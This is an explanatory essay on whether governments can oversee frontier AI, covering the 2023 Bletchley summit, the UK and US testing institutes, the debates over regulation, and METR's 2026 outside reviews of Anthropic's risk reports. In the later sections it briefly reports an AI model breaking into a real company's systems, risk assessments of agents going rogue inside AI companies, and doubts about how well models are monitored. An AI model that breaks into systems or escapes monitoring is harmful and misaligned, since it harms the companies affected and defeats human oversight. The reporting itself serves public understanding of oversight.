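# Can governments guide AI development responsibly? The 2023 Bletchley debate and the evidence since

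## The question put to governments at Bletchley Park in 2023

The AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was the first international meeting of governments on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted it at Bletchley Park, the country estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners.

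A year earlier the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code, and its success set off a race to build stronger systems. Governments had played little part in making this technology and employed few people with first-hand knowledge of it. The summit therefore raised the question of whether a state could understand systems it had not built and steer the companies that had built them. Some people in the debate around the summit thought that no one in government could get it right, while others thought that only governments could do the job and that they could acquire the expertise they lacked.

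### Frontier AI and its makers

The AI models at issue are programs that get their abilities from training. Developers use specialised chips to run huge amounts of text and other data through a program, adjusting its internal settings until it predicts the data well. The resulting model can draft a contract or answer a chemistry question, though nobody designed it for either task.

Frontier AI meant the most capable of these general-purpose models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included narrower systems that could cause harm. Because this definition is relative, the frontier models of November 2023 have long since fallen behind it, and a government that wants to monitor the frontier has to keep learning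 what the newest models can do. The signatories also accepted that frontier models' capabilities were hard to predict because they were not fully understood.

Few companies could build such models, mainly because of the cost. Training one took researchers whom few employers could afford and thousands of scarce chips. The summit's statement on testing gives a fair list of the developers who mattered in 2023: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Of these ten, Google and Google DeepMind belonged to the same corporate group, and only Google DeepMind and Mistral AI had their headquarters outside the United States. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that 20 of the 40 industry bodies on the wider guest list had American headquarters.

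Some time after the summit, the UK's technology secretary said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to a government release in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. The figure is only a rough guide to who controlled the frontier, because owning chips is a different business from making the best models.

Knowledge about AI models was as concentrated as hardware. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2023, most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them. UK ministers acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

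### What governments and companies agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, and New Zealand joined a year later. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), had defended inviting China in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

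The signatories agreed that frontier models might cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or a loss of control, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies in response, including more openness from developers, tools for safety testing, and "relevant public sector capability". The last item implied that governments did not yet have that capability. The Declaration contained no binding rules or penalties. Its most definite results were a further summit and support for an international research network. The countries present also agreed to a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

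The British and American governments both used the occasion to announce new institutions. Rappler reported in *US to launch AI safety institute* that on 1 November the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States would set up an AI safety institute, and told the companies and academics in the audience that government could not do it alone. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long written technical standards. It would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to try out new evaluations.

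The UK launched its own AI Safety Institute the next day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and staffed with AI researchers. Sunak argued that the institute was needed because developers should not be the only people testing their own models. The government said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

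The summit's main agreement with industry was on pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its public release. Ten countries, the European Union and the ten companies named above took part in the session on testing. China did not, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent, although both Chinese companies were on the summit's guest list. Accounts differ on how much the session achieved. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants agreed to "state-led testing" of models before their release, and the companies committed to supporting independent evaluation of their next models.

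The session's own statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is softer. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and they recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen. The participants as a whole expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. They did not set a deadline for companies to hand over models, decide how much access testers would have, or attach any consequence to a bad result.

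In 2023 the companies therefore gave voluntary access to their models, by agreement rather than under any law. They had already promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the British government said it would seek the same for the institute. This could work well as long as the companies saw a benefit in it, but it left open what a government would do if one of them declined.

Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Others raised the idea that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with the model presumed dangerous until then, or that governments should begin testing models during training. The chair recorded these ideas for discussion at future sessions.

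### The complaint from unions and civil society

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They objected that the summit was a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They wanted ministers to deal with harms that were already happening, such as employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces relying on discredited software to predict crime.

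The complaint about who attended was partly right. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 confirmed attendees under academia and civil society and 40 under industry. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which the TUC named among the letter's supporters, were on the list. But no trade union was, and the statement on testing carried only the names of governments and companies.

The summit's organisers did not accept that they had to choose between working on frontier risks and working on existing harms. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported a view among participants that both were possible and that existing harms deserved the same energy. The new institute's first plans included evaluations of bias, privacy harms and psychological effects as well as weapons-related capabilities.

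This answer addresses the agenda but not the harder question of capacity. A government needs machine-learning researchers, biologists, secret knowledge and the cooperation of perhaps ten companies to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It needs inspectors, a complaints procedure and access to the records of many thousands of employers to stop unfair dismissal by algorithm. A state might be good at the first task and hopeless at the second. An institute without regulatory powers could measure bias in a model but could not help someone who had lost a job or a loan.

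Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. On that view, a government first had to show that it could supervise its own departments. The signatories also argued that dealing successfully with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. The summit's hosts put their hopes in a specialist institution for frontier AI. Both approaches may be sound, but they compete for the same money and ministerial attention.

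### State capacity and the three tasks of guidance

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. People often speak of it as a single quantity that a country has more or less of, which hides the fact that a government can be rich in one ingredient and destitute in another. For AI it has six parts:

- Expertise. The UK's institute began with the Taskforce's research team as its core, so that it did not have to start by advertising for staff.
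- Access to information. In 2023 no government could check the companies' own test results without the companies' help.
- Money and computing power. The British government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised the institute priority use of public supercomputers.
- Legal authority. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator able to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026); the UK's testing institute can do neither.
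- Speed. A bill to put the American testing centre into law was only getting through a House committee in June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), more than two and a half years after Raimondo had announced the centre.
- Independence from industry and party politics. By November 2026 staff of the same American centre were reporting to the White House, which prompted the concerns described in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

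An agency needs both expertise and access to models. Skilled evaluators can do little without a model to evaluate, and a legal right to demand one is of little use if nobody at the agency knows what to do with it. Speed and independence can also conflict, since an agency close to the head of government may get quick decisions but have to please whoever makes them.

"Guiding AI responsibly" also involves three tasks. The first is finding out what the models can do, how they fail and whether their safeguards work, which requires mostly expertise, access and computing power. The second is setting binding rules, in law or some other form, for what developers must and may not do, before the technology has moved on. The third is making sure the rules are followed and serve the public interest. Someone has to check whether companies comply, act when they do not, and resist regulatory capture, the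 bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to govern. A rule that every company obeys may still fail to serve the public if the companies wrote it for their own convenience. This third task depends mostly on legal authority and independence.

Bletchley was overwhelmingly about the first task. The governments there promised to learn, and left most of the second task to later summits or their own legislatures. The open letter was largely about the third task, and about people for whom better knowledge of frontier models would change little. Whether governments can guide AI depends a good deal on which of the three tasks is meant.

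### The institutions and their names

Three public bodies recur in this debate, and two have changed their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that month about a new team on criminal misuse. In July 2026, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. AISI still tests models by agreement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement in August 2026 without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

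The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, as the research organisation SSTI reported. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters used in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This second change was probably made because President Trump had signed an order two weeks earlier to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). All three names refer to the same body. Its remit still rests on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

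The European Union took a different course. It was still negotiating its AI Act when the summit met. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | Successive names | Founded | Legal powers over frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute, AISI (February 2025) | Taskforce announced April 2023; institute launched November 2023 | None; access to models is voluntary |
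| United States | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI (2025); CAISSI (2026) | Announced November 2023 | None to compel testing; works by voluntary agreement |
| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act for the Commission, which can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

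## Arguments that governments cannot guide AI, and the replies

The institutions that governments founded after Bletchley all rested on the assumption that officials could learn enough about frontier AI to supervise its makers. Many well-informed people doubted this in 2023, but for different reasons. The differences matter because hiring can fix a shortage of experts but not a slow legislature.

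### What officials did not know

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the doubt most simply. In the spring of 2023 Elon Musk and other technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Schmidt opposed a pause because he thought it would help China, and he did not want the government to take charge either. Its response "today" would be clumsy, he told the *Australian Financial Review*, because "there are very few people in government who understand this stuff", according to Prakash (2023) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. A month later he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that he would much rather have "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. Put together, the two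 interviews give this argument:

1. Few people in government understand frontier AI.
2. People who regulate a technology they do not understand do it badly.
3. The companies understand it better, and can agree on limits among themselves.
4. So the companies should set the limits, at least to begin with.

The first premise was hard to dispute. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found little direct evidence about how well prepared governments were, but they cited figures on recruitment in the United States. Fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs there went to work for the government, while more than 65 per cent joined private companies. The figures come from a 2017 source, so they describe the supply of recruits before any testing institute existed.

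In April, Schmidt claimed that the government lacked experts, not that it could not get them. A shortage of experts today is as good a reason for hiring as for standing aside. Hetzner's account of the May interview attributes a stronger claim to Schmidt, paraphrasing him as believing that no one outside the industry could know enough to say where the reasonable limits lie. In the remarks that Hetzner quotes directly, Schmidt makes the milder complaint that early regulation is always too restrictive.

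Schmidt's record also supports the milder reading. He had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged the country to put $40 billion into developing the technology. Reuel and colleagues list a 2021 report by Schmidt and others, presumably the commission's, among the works that treated the need for more technical experts in AI governance as a priority. He is unlikely to have given priority to that need if he thought the state could never acquire such experts.

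Even the strong version would prove less than it seems to, because the group of people "outside the industry" changes. A researcher who leaves a company for a ministry brings their knowledge with them. That knowledge goes stale within a year or two, so a government has to keep recruiting and keep getting access to new models.

The third premise is the weak one. In the April interview Schmidt said that large models showed emergent behaviour "we don't understand", and worried that companies would "rush to release without knowing what we're doing". By his account, the companies knew more than the government but still not enough. They were also competitors, and each could gain by breaking a pact that the others kept. Someone would have to check that they complied, and would need much of the expertise that Schmidt found missing in Washington.

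Nobody had some of the knowledge that governments lacked. Reuel and colleagues compared AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research and found that many of the rules assumed tools that did not exist. In 2024 there was no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model, and a wide range of risks had no evaluations. Governments could not have solved this by hiring experts or by leaving the matter to industry.

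### The pacing problem

A well-staffed government might still be too slow. Technology tends to change faster than laws and agencies can, which is known as the pacing problem. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that AI made this problem close to insoluble. Ian Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI, one of the ten companies in the Bletchley session on testing. They pointed out that the computing power behind the strongest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the EU had needed ten years or more to bring in its rules for digital platforms. A law on AI would therefore be out of date by the time it took effect. They predicted that models would have changed beyond recognition before the EU's AI Act applied in full, from 2026. They were about right on the timetable, since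 the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, explains how AI rules become outdated. Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by setting a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers then found that they could get large gains from a further round of training, which produced the so-called reasoning models. According to Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, many of the older thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. The same thresholds also apply to more and more small firms as training runs that were once considered huge become ordinary.

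Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. OpenAI changes its models almost weekly but remains the same company, and a rule for the company can cover everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. A legislature could adopt this remedy now, so his objection applies only to one way of drafting the law.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, propose another way for regulation to keep pace. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards and keep revising them, and the standards would become legal requirements over time. The law could then require developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, while the standard defines what counts as a competent assessment that year. They accept much of the pacing argument, warning that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology.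 Their solution also depends on officials who can tell a good revision from a self-serving one, so that much of the pacing problem becomes the problem of expertise again.

The legislature itself remains slow, and it still has to pass the law that creates the regulator and approve the regulator's budget each year, because a standards committee has no power to do either.

### Power in the hands of companies

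Bremmer and Suleyman's second argument was that companies hold the power over AI. Outside China, a handful of them decide what the strongest models can do, who may use them and where. They guard their computing power and algorithms, and they alone understand most of what they are making. Because governments "neither understand nor control AI", Bremmer and Suleyman concluded, these companies' decisions would set its course for at least the next few years, whatever officials in Brussels or Washington did.

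Governments would be no better off if the leading companies lost control of their models, because a state that can supervise ten companies may have no way to supervise everyone with a copy. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, but within a week of the announcement in February 2023 people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recount.

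Suleyman had an obvious interest in the matter because he was chief executive of Inflection. He and Bremmer proposed in their essay that technology companies attend international summits and sign any agreement, which would have suited him. They also argued, less conveniently for him, that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, that the voluntary pledges Inflection and six other companies made in July 2023 were no substitute for binding law, and that states should always keep a final veto.

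That veto shows the gap in the argument from power. A company can have complete practical control over a product and still have to obey a law about it. The essay gives the examples of the EU's rules on personal data and digital markets, which governments passed once they had "summoned the political will". The companies' information and head start are large advantages that make regulation harder, but courts can still enforce the law against them.

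The question in the essay's subtitle was whether states could learn to govern AI before it was too late, and GZERO Media, the news company that Bremmer founded, summed up the answer as yes. That yes was conditional on regulators having direct access to the most important models, a system for auditing them and the right people to run it. Internationally, the two men proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, arrangements to prevent an arms race between the United States and China, and a board to deal with AI crises as financial authorities deal with banking ones. Governments lacked most of these capacities in 2023. The essay argues that they were failing and had little time left, but not that they were bound to fail.

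### Regulatory capture

A government might acquire experts, speed and authority and then use them to benefit the wrong people. Ball explains this danger with public choice economics, which treats a regulator as a group of individuals with their own incentives. Officials in a technical field know less than the companies they oversee. They meet the companies' staff constantly, find it hard not to defer to them, and come to see problems as the companies do. Even without bribery, the rules end up serving the business interests of the largest firms, which may welcome an expensive rule if it keeps out smaller competitors.

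Anderljung and colleagues attribute regulatory capture to a lack of expertise, because a regulator that cannot check what a company tells it has little choice but to believe it. They suggest involving many interest groups in rule-making, relying on independent experts, reviewing rules regularly, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they work for a company they regulated. Several contributors to the paper worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper also discusses licences for frontier developers, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one, so a reader might suspect self-interest. It acknowledges, however, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggests subsidies for smaller developers. The list of contributors may mostly reflect where the expertise was in 2023, but that concentration of expertise in companies also makes capture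 more likely.

The danger is greatest in the technical standards that most AI laws refer to, many of which are written by industry staff. Reuel and colleagues observe that this does little harm when a standard covers whether two devices work together, but that a standard defining a developer's legal duties affects its profits. A developer's employees who work on such a standard help decide how much the law will cost their employer.

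Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. He worries more about teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, whose work AI may threaten and who are among the strongest lobbies in American politics. A single AI regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. They could demand, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball thinks such conflicts belong in a legislature, where politicians have to take responsibility for the choice.

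He may be right about the lobbies, but they are strong in legislatures too. Capture is also a poor argument for governments to stay out altogether. If companies bend a regulator's rules because they know more and have more at stake, they will bend rules they write themselves even more easily.

### What Sunak's case for the state proves

In his speech six days before the summit, Sunak gave three reasons why government had to be involved. He said companies were racing one another and did not always understand what their models could become capable of, so the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

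The remark about homework establishes that someone other than the developer should assess its AI systems. That could equally be a university, a nonprofit or a ministry.

National security is a better reason for choosing the state, because tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. OpenAI came to the same view three years later, when it listed classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing among the things that no private company could replicate. But this reason covers only part of the field, since no one needs a security clearance to find out whether a hiring program discriminates. And a government that holds the secrets in one department and employs the machine-learning researchers in another still has to bring the two together.

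Legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide. Voters can remove a government, and a government can bind people who never agreed to its rules, whereas a company answers to its owners. All this can be true of a government that is incompetent at guiding AI. If Sunak had argued only from legitimacy, he would have given no reason to believe that governments are able to guide AI, even if only they are entitled to.

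He did support the second claim separately, citing the taskforce's money, researchers and access to models. In October 2023 these were evidence only of effort, since the institute did not yet exist. The access was also voluntary, so AI companies could still refuse it.

Sunak claimed power for the state but said Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This is very close to Schmidt's second premise. Both men thought officials knew too little to make good rules, but Schmidt would have let the companies try first, while Sunak wanted the government to learn. The choice between these positions depends on how far one trusts competing companies to restrain themselves while officials are learning.

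### Whether a government can hire the experts

Anderljung and colleagues argue that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly once they exist. They describe increasingly strict responses, starting with voluntary standards and certificates. The next step is a supervisory authority that can demand information, fine companies and bar them from the market. The last, for the most dangerous activities only, is to require a licence to release a model and possibly to develop one.

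Every rung above the first requires competent staff. The paper says effective regulation requires expertise and that governments should make recruiting experts a priority, but it leaves open whether they can. The contributors called TechCongress, a programme that places engineers and computer scientists with members of the US Congress, promising but probably insufficient.

Reuel and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to illustrate why governments need technical experts. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully grasp the risks of the flight-control software involved, so it was treated as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. In AI, they argue, experts are needed at every stage: to tell ministers what the systems can do, to turn terms such as "high risk" into criteria that can be checked, and to catch companies that break the rules. They also acknowledge that researchers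 who take government jobs usually accept much lower salaries.

A natural objection is that fixed pay scales and slow hiring keep experts out of government. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, grants in a 2025 footnote that such rules can do this. But he writes that the British and American institutes had by most accounts "staffed themselves ably" with people willing to put up with the obstacles, so he does not count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. Because Ball is a critic, this is better evidence than a minister's claim would be. It shows that a small institute with a strong sense of mission could recruit in its first eighteen months or so. It is weaker evidence that the same institute could keep its people for ten years, or that a regulator several times the size could find enough of them.

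### Private regulators with public licences

Ball's own objections to a government regulator are about tools, money and trust. Overseeing AI will require heavy use of AI, but agencies are slow to adopt new technology, for legal and cultural reasons that he takes from Jennifer Pahlka's book on American bureaucracy. Legislatures also underfund agencies even when they support the agencies' work. His example is the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which had support from both parties but was running on outdated computer systems. Companies also need a neutral go-between for sensitive information, because they will not share it with an official who may later use it against them, and sharing it directly with each other could bring an antitrust investigation.

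The complaint about money is the strongest, because a law cannot guarantee next year's budget. The complaint about trust can also count in a regulator's favor, since a regulator that companies never fear is probably not doing much. All three complaints reflect a more general point from Ball, who says that people who dislike monopolies take it for granted that regulation should be a monopoly.

His alternative is private governance, that is, oversight by non-government bodies. It borrows from an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

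1. A legislature sets up a public commission to license private regulators. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. An AI developer may sign up with one of the licensed regulators, or with none.
3. The private regulator publishes standards for safety and security, certifies the developers that meet them and audits each developer once a year.
4. In return, the certified developer gains protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which an injured person can sue.
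5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private regulator withdraws it because the developer has broken the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licences.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a regulator that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

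Companies would join to get the protection from lawsuits. Ball also thinks this protection is fair, because nobody can sue a telephone company when a fraudster uses the phone, and he expects AI to support other activities much as the telephone network does. He fears that without some such arrangement, judges and juries with no knowledge of AI will set the first real standards through a series of unusual cases. He would consider weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage.

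Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball's answer is collective punishment. If one company causes a disaster under a lax regulator, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and other companies that used it lose their protection from lawsuits too, even if they did nothing wrong. This gives companies a reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. But the threat may be too sweeping to be credible. If one regulator had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well be reluctant to do that.

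The scheme also needs a competent state. Somebody on the commission has to judge whether an applicant's tests are adequate and whether an auditor missed something it should have caught. Ball recognises this and would give seats to officials such as the director of NIST or of its AI institute. The government would need far fewer experts than if it did all the testing itself, but they would have to be skilled enough to check the testers' and auditors' work.

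Private bodies are also short of qualified people. Reuel and colleagues note that outside auditors may be able to pay more than a ministry, but in 2024 few organisations could evaluate frontier models or assess their risks. Many of the people qualified to work for these auditors would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry staff off the boards and capping the proportion of employees from the industry. Others propose much the same measures for government regulators, who have much the same problem.

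### The first evidence from outside evaluators

Private oversight got an early, partial trial in 2026, without a licensing commission and without giving companies protection from lawsuits in return. The main examiner was METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the main company it examined was Anthropic. METR began the year with a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

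Over the same months, METR was reviewing the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of part of the February report and said that it expected Anthropic to change the public version. Outside scrutiny had a less direct effect in August, when Anthropic was gathering records to share with METR and found a set that its own search had missed. These records included another case of a model breaking into a real company's systems, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

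In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. The arrangement began in October with six people from METR, and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company could require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports but could not veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). By then Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord, under which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI also gave outside evaluators access later in the autumn.

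Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It would therefore show the evidence to outside evaluators and let them report their conclusions. These evaluators should be experts who hold no shares in the company.

METR's best-known review of that autumn came out five days after this announcement, but it was written under older, weaker terms, without the new access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

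The subject was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any misalignment that remained. From these claims, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring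 was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A company let a nonprofit tell the public that the company was right for the wrong reasons. How much this proves depends on the reviews that are never published. Dropping the veto was a real improvement because, when a developer can veto reviews, the public sees only the criticism the developer tolerates and cannot tell whether reviewers found no other problems or the developer blocked their reviews.

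METR published two further pieces on 5 November, with greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removal and described the missing evidence as best it could.

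The reason may be sound, since safety researchers fear a race between developers. But readers have little means of checking the verdict. The public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better only to the extent that METR is independent and competent.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR is not independent enough. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. This was in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. The end of the veto answers part of the complaint, but the rest stands. METR can publish and complain, but it lacks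 the state power that a bank supervisor can fall back on.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out what good outside scrutiny requires: expert evaluators, enough access, enough time and money, and findings that reach the public or a regulator. Anthropic's arrangement does fairly well on expertise and access, is open to doubt on staffing, and delivers the findings without much of the evidence. More importantly, Anthropic writes the standard itself, whereas in Ball's scheme a private regulator writes it and can withdraw a valuable legal protection. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's own safety policy, so METR was measuring the models against a threshold that Anthropic had set and could change, and that has no legal consequence when a model crosses it.

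### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI took a position on that question in June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a set of proposals for the US Congress. It said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards ...". The company proposed making the American testing centre, then called CAISI, permanent in law and requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before release. It also wanted private assessors, certified by CAISI, but opposed the kind of blanket protection from liability that Ball would offer developers as an incentive.

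OpenAI sided with those who think a government can build expertise. It said CAISI should be able to hire quickly and offer competitive pay, as the government had done for its semiconductor programme, and should take on new duties only as it acquired the staff and money for them. Testing would become compulsory after CAISI had the capacity to do it, which is the order Anderljung and colleagues had recommended.

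The blueprint gives government less power to decide than its opening pages suggest. CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend precautions, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it was short of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, which is a fair concern, but it also means that models could be released untested whenever Congress underfunds CAISI.

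## How governments handled earlier technologies and earlier AI duties

Congress has already created one body of technical experts and then stopped funding it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1974 to advise members on science and technology, and its board was split equally between the two parties. Over two decades, its staff and outside specialists produced about 750 reports, some of them unwelcome. In 1984, while President Reagan was promoting a space-based shield against Soviet missiles, the physicist Ashton Carter advised Congress in an OTA paper that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on.

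Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and their cuts included Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $20 million a year, closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its reports took too long and that it leaned towards the Democrats, but few argued that its staff were incompetent. OTA recruited and kept technical experts for twenty-one years, which is evidence against the claim that governments cannot do so. But its good work did little to protect it once a new majority saw no use for it. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could reopen it by funding it, but attempts to do so have failed.

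### A regulator that relied on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more staff and money than OTA, and the legal power to ground aircraft. It had too few engineers to check every part of every new design, so for decades it had let manufacturers' employees do some of the checks for it. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work. An engineer who found a problem had to raise it inside a company that was racing Airbus to deliver aircraft.

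The Boeing 737 MAX carried software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. Boeing's staff withheld information from the FAA, which is one reason the agency's engineers missed the danger. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the officials who decided what training airline crews would need. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

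Delegation was defensible in principle. Very few passengers had died on American airlines in the decade before the crashes, and no agency could afford to duplicate a manufacturer's whole engineering staff. But the FAA had too few people who could tell which work it could safely leave to Boeing. AI companies that test their own models are in much the same position as Boeing was, except that in 2023 neither the British nor the American government could have stopped a release over test results.

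### Digital services and vaccines

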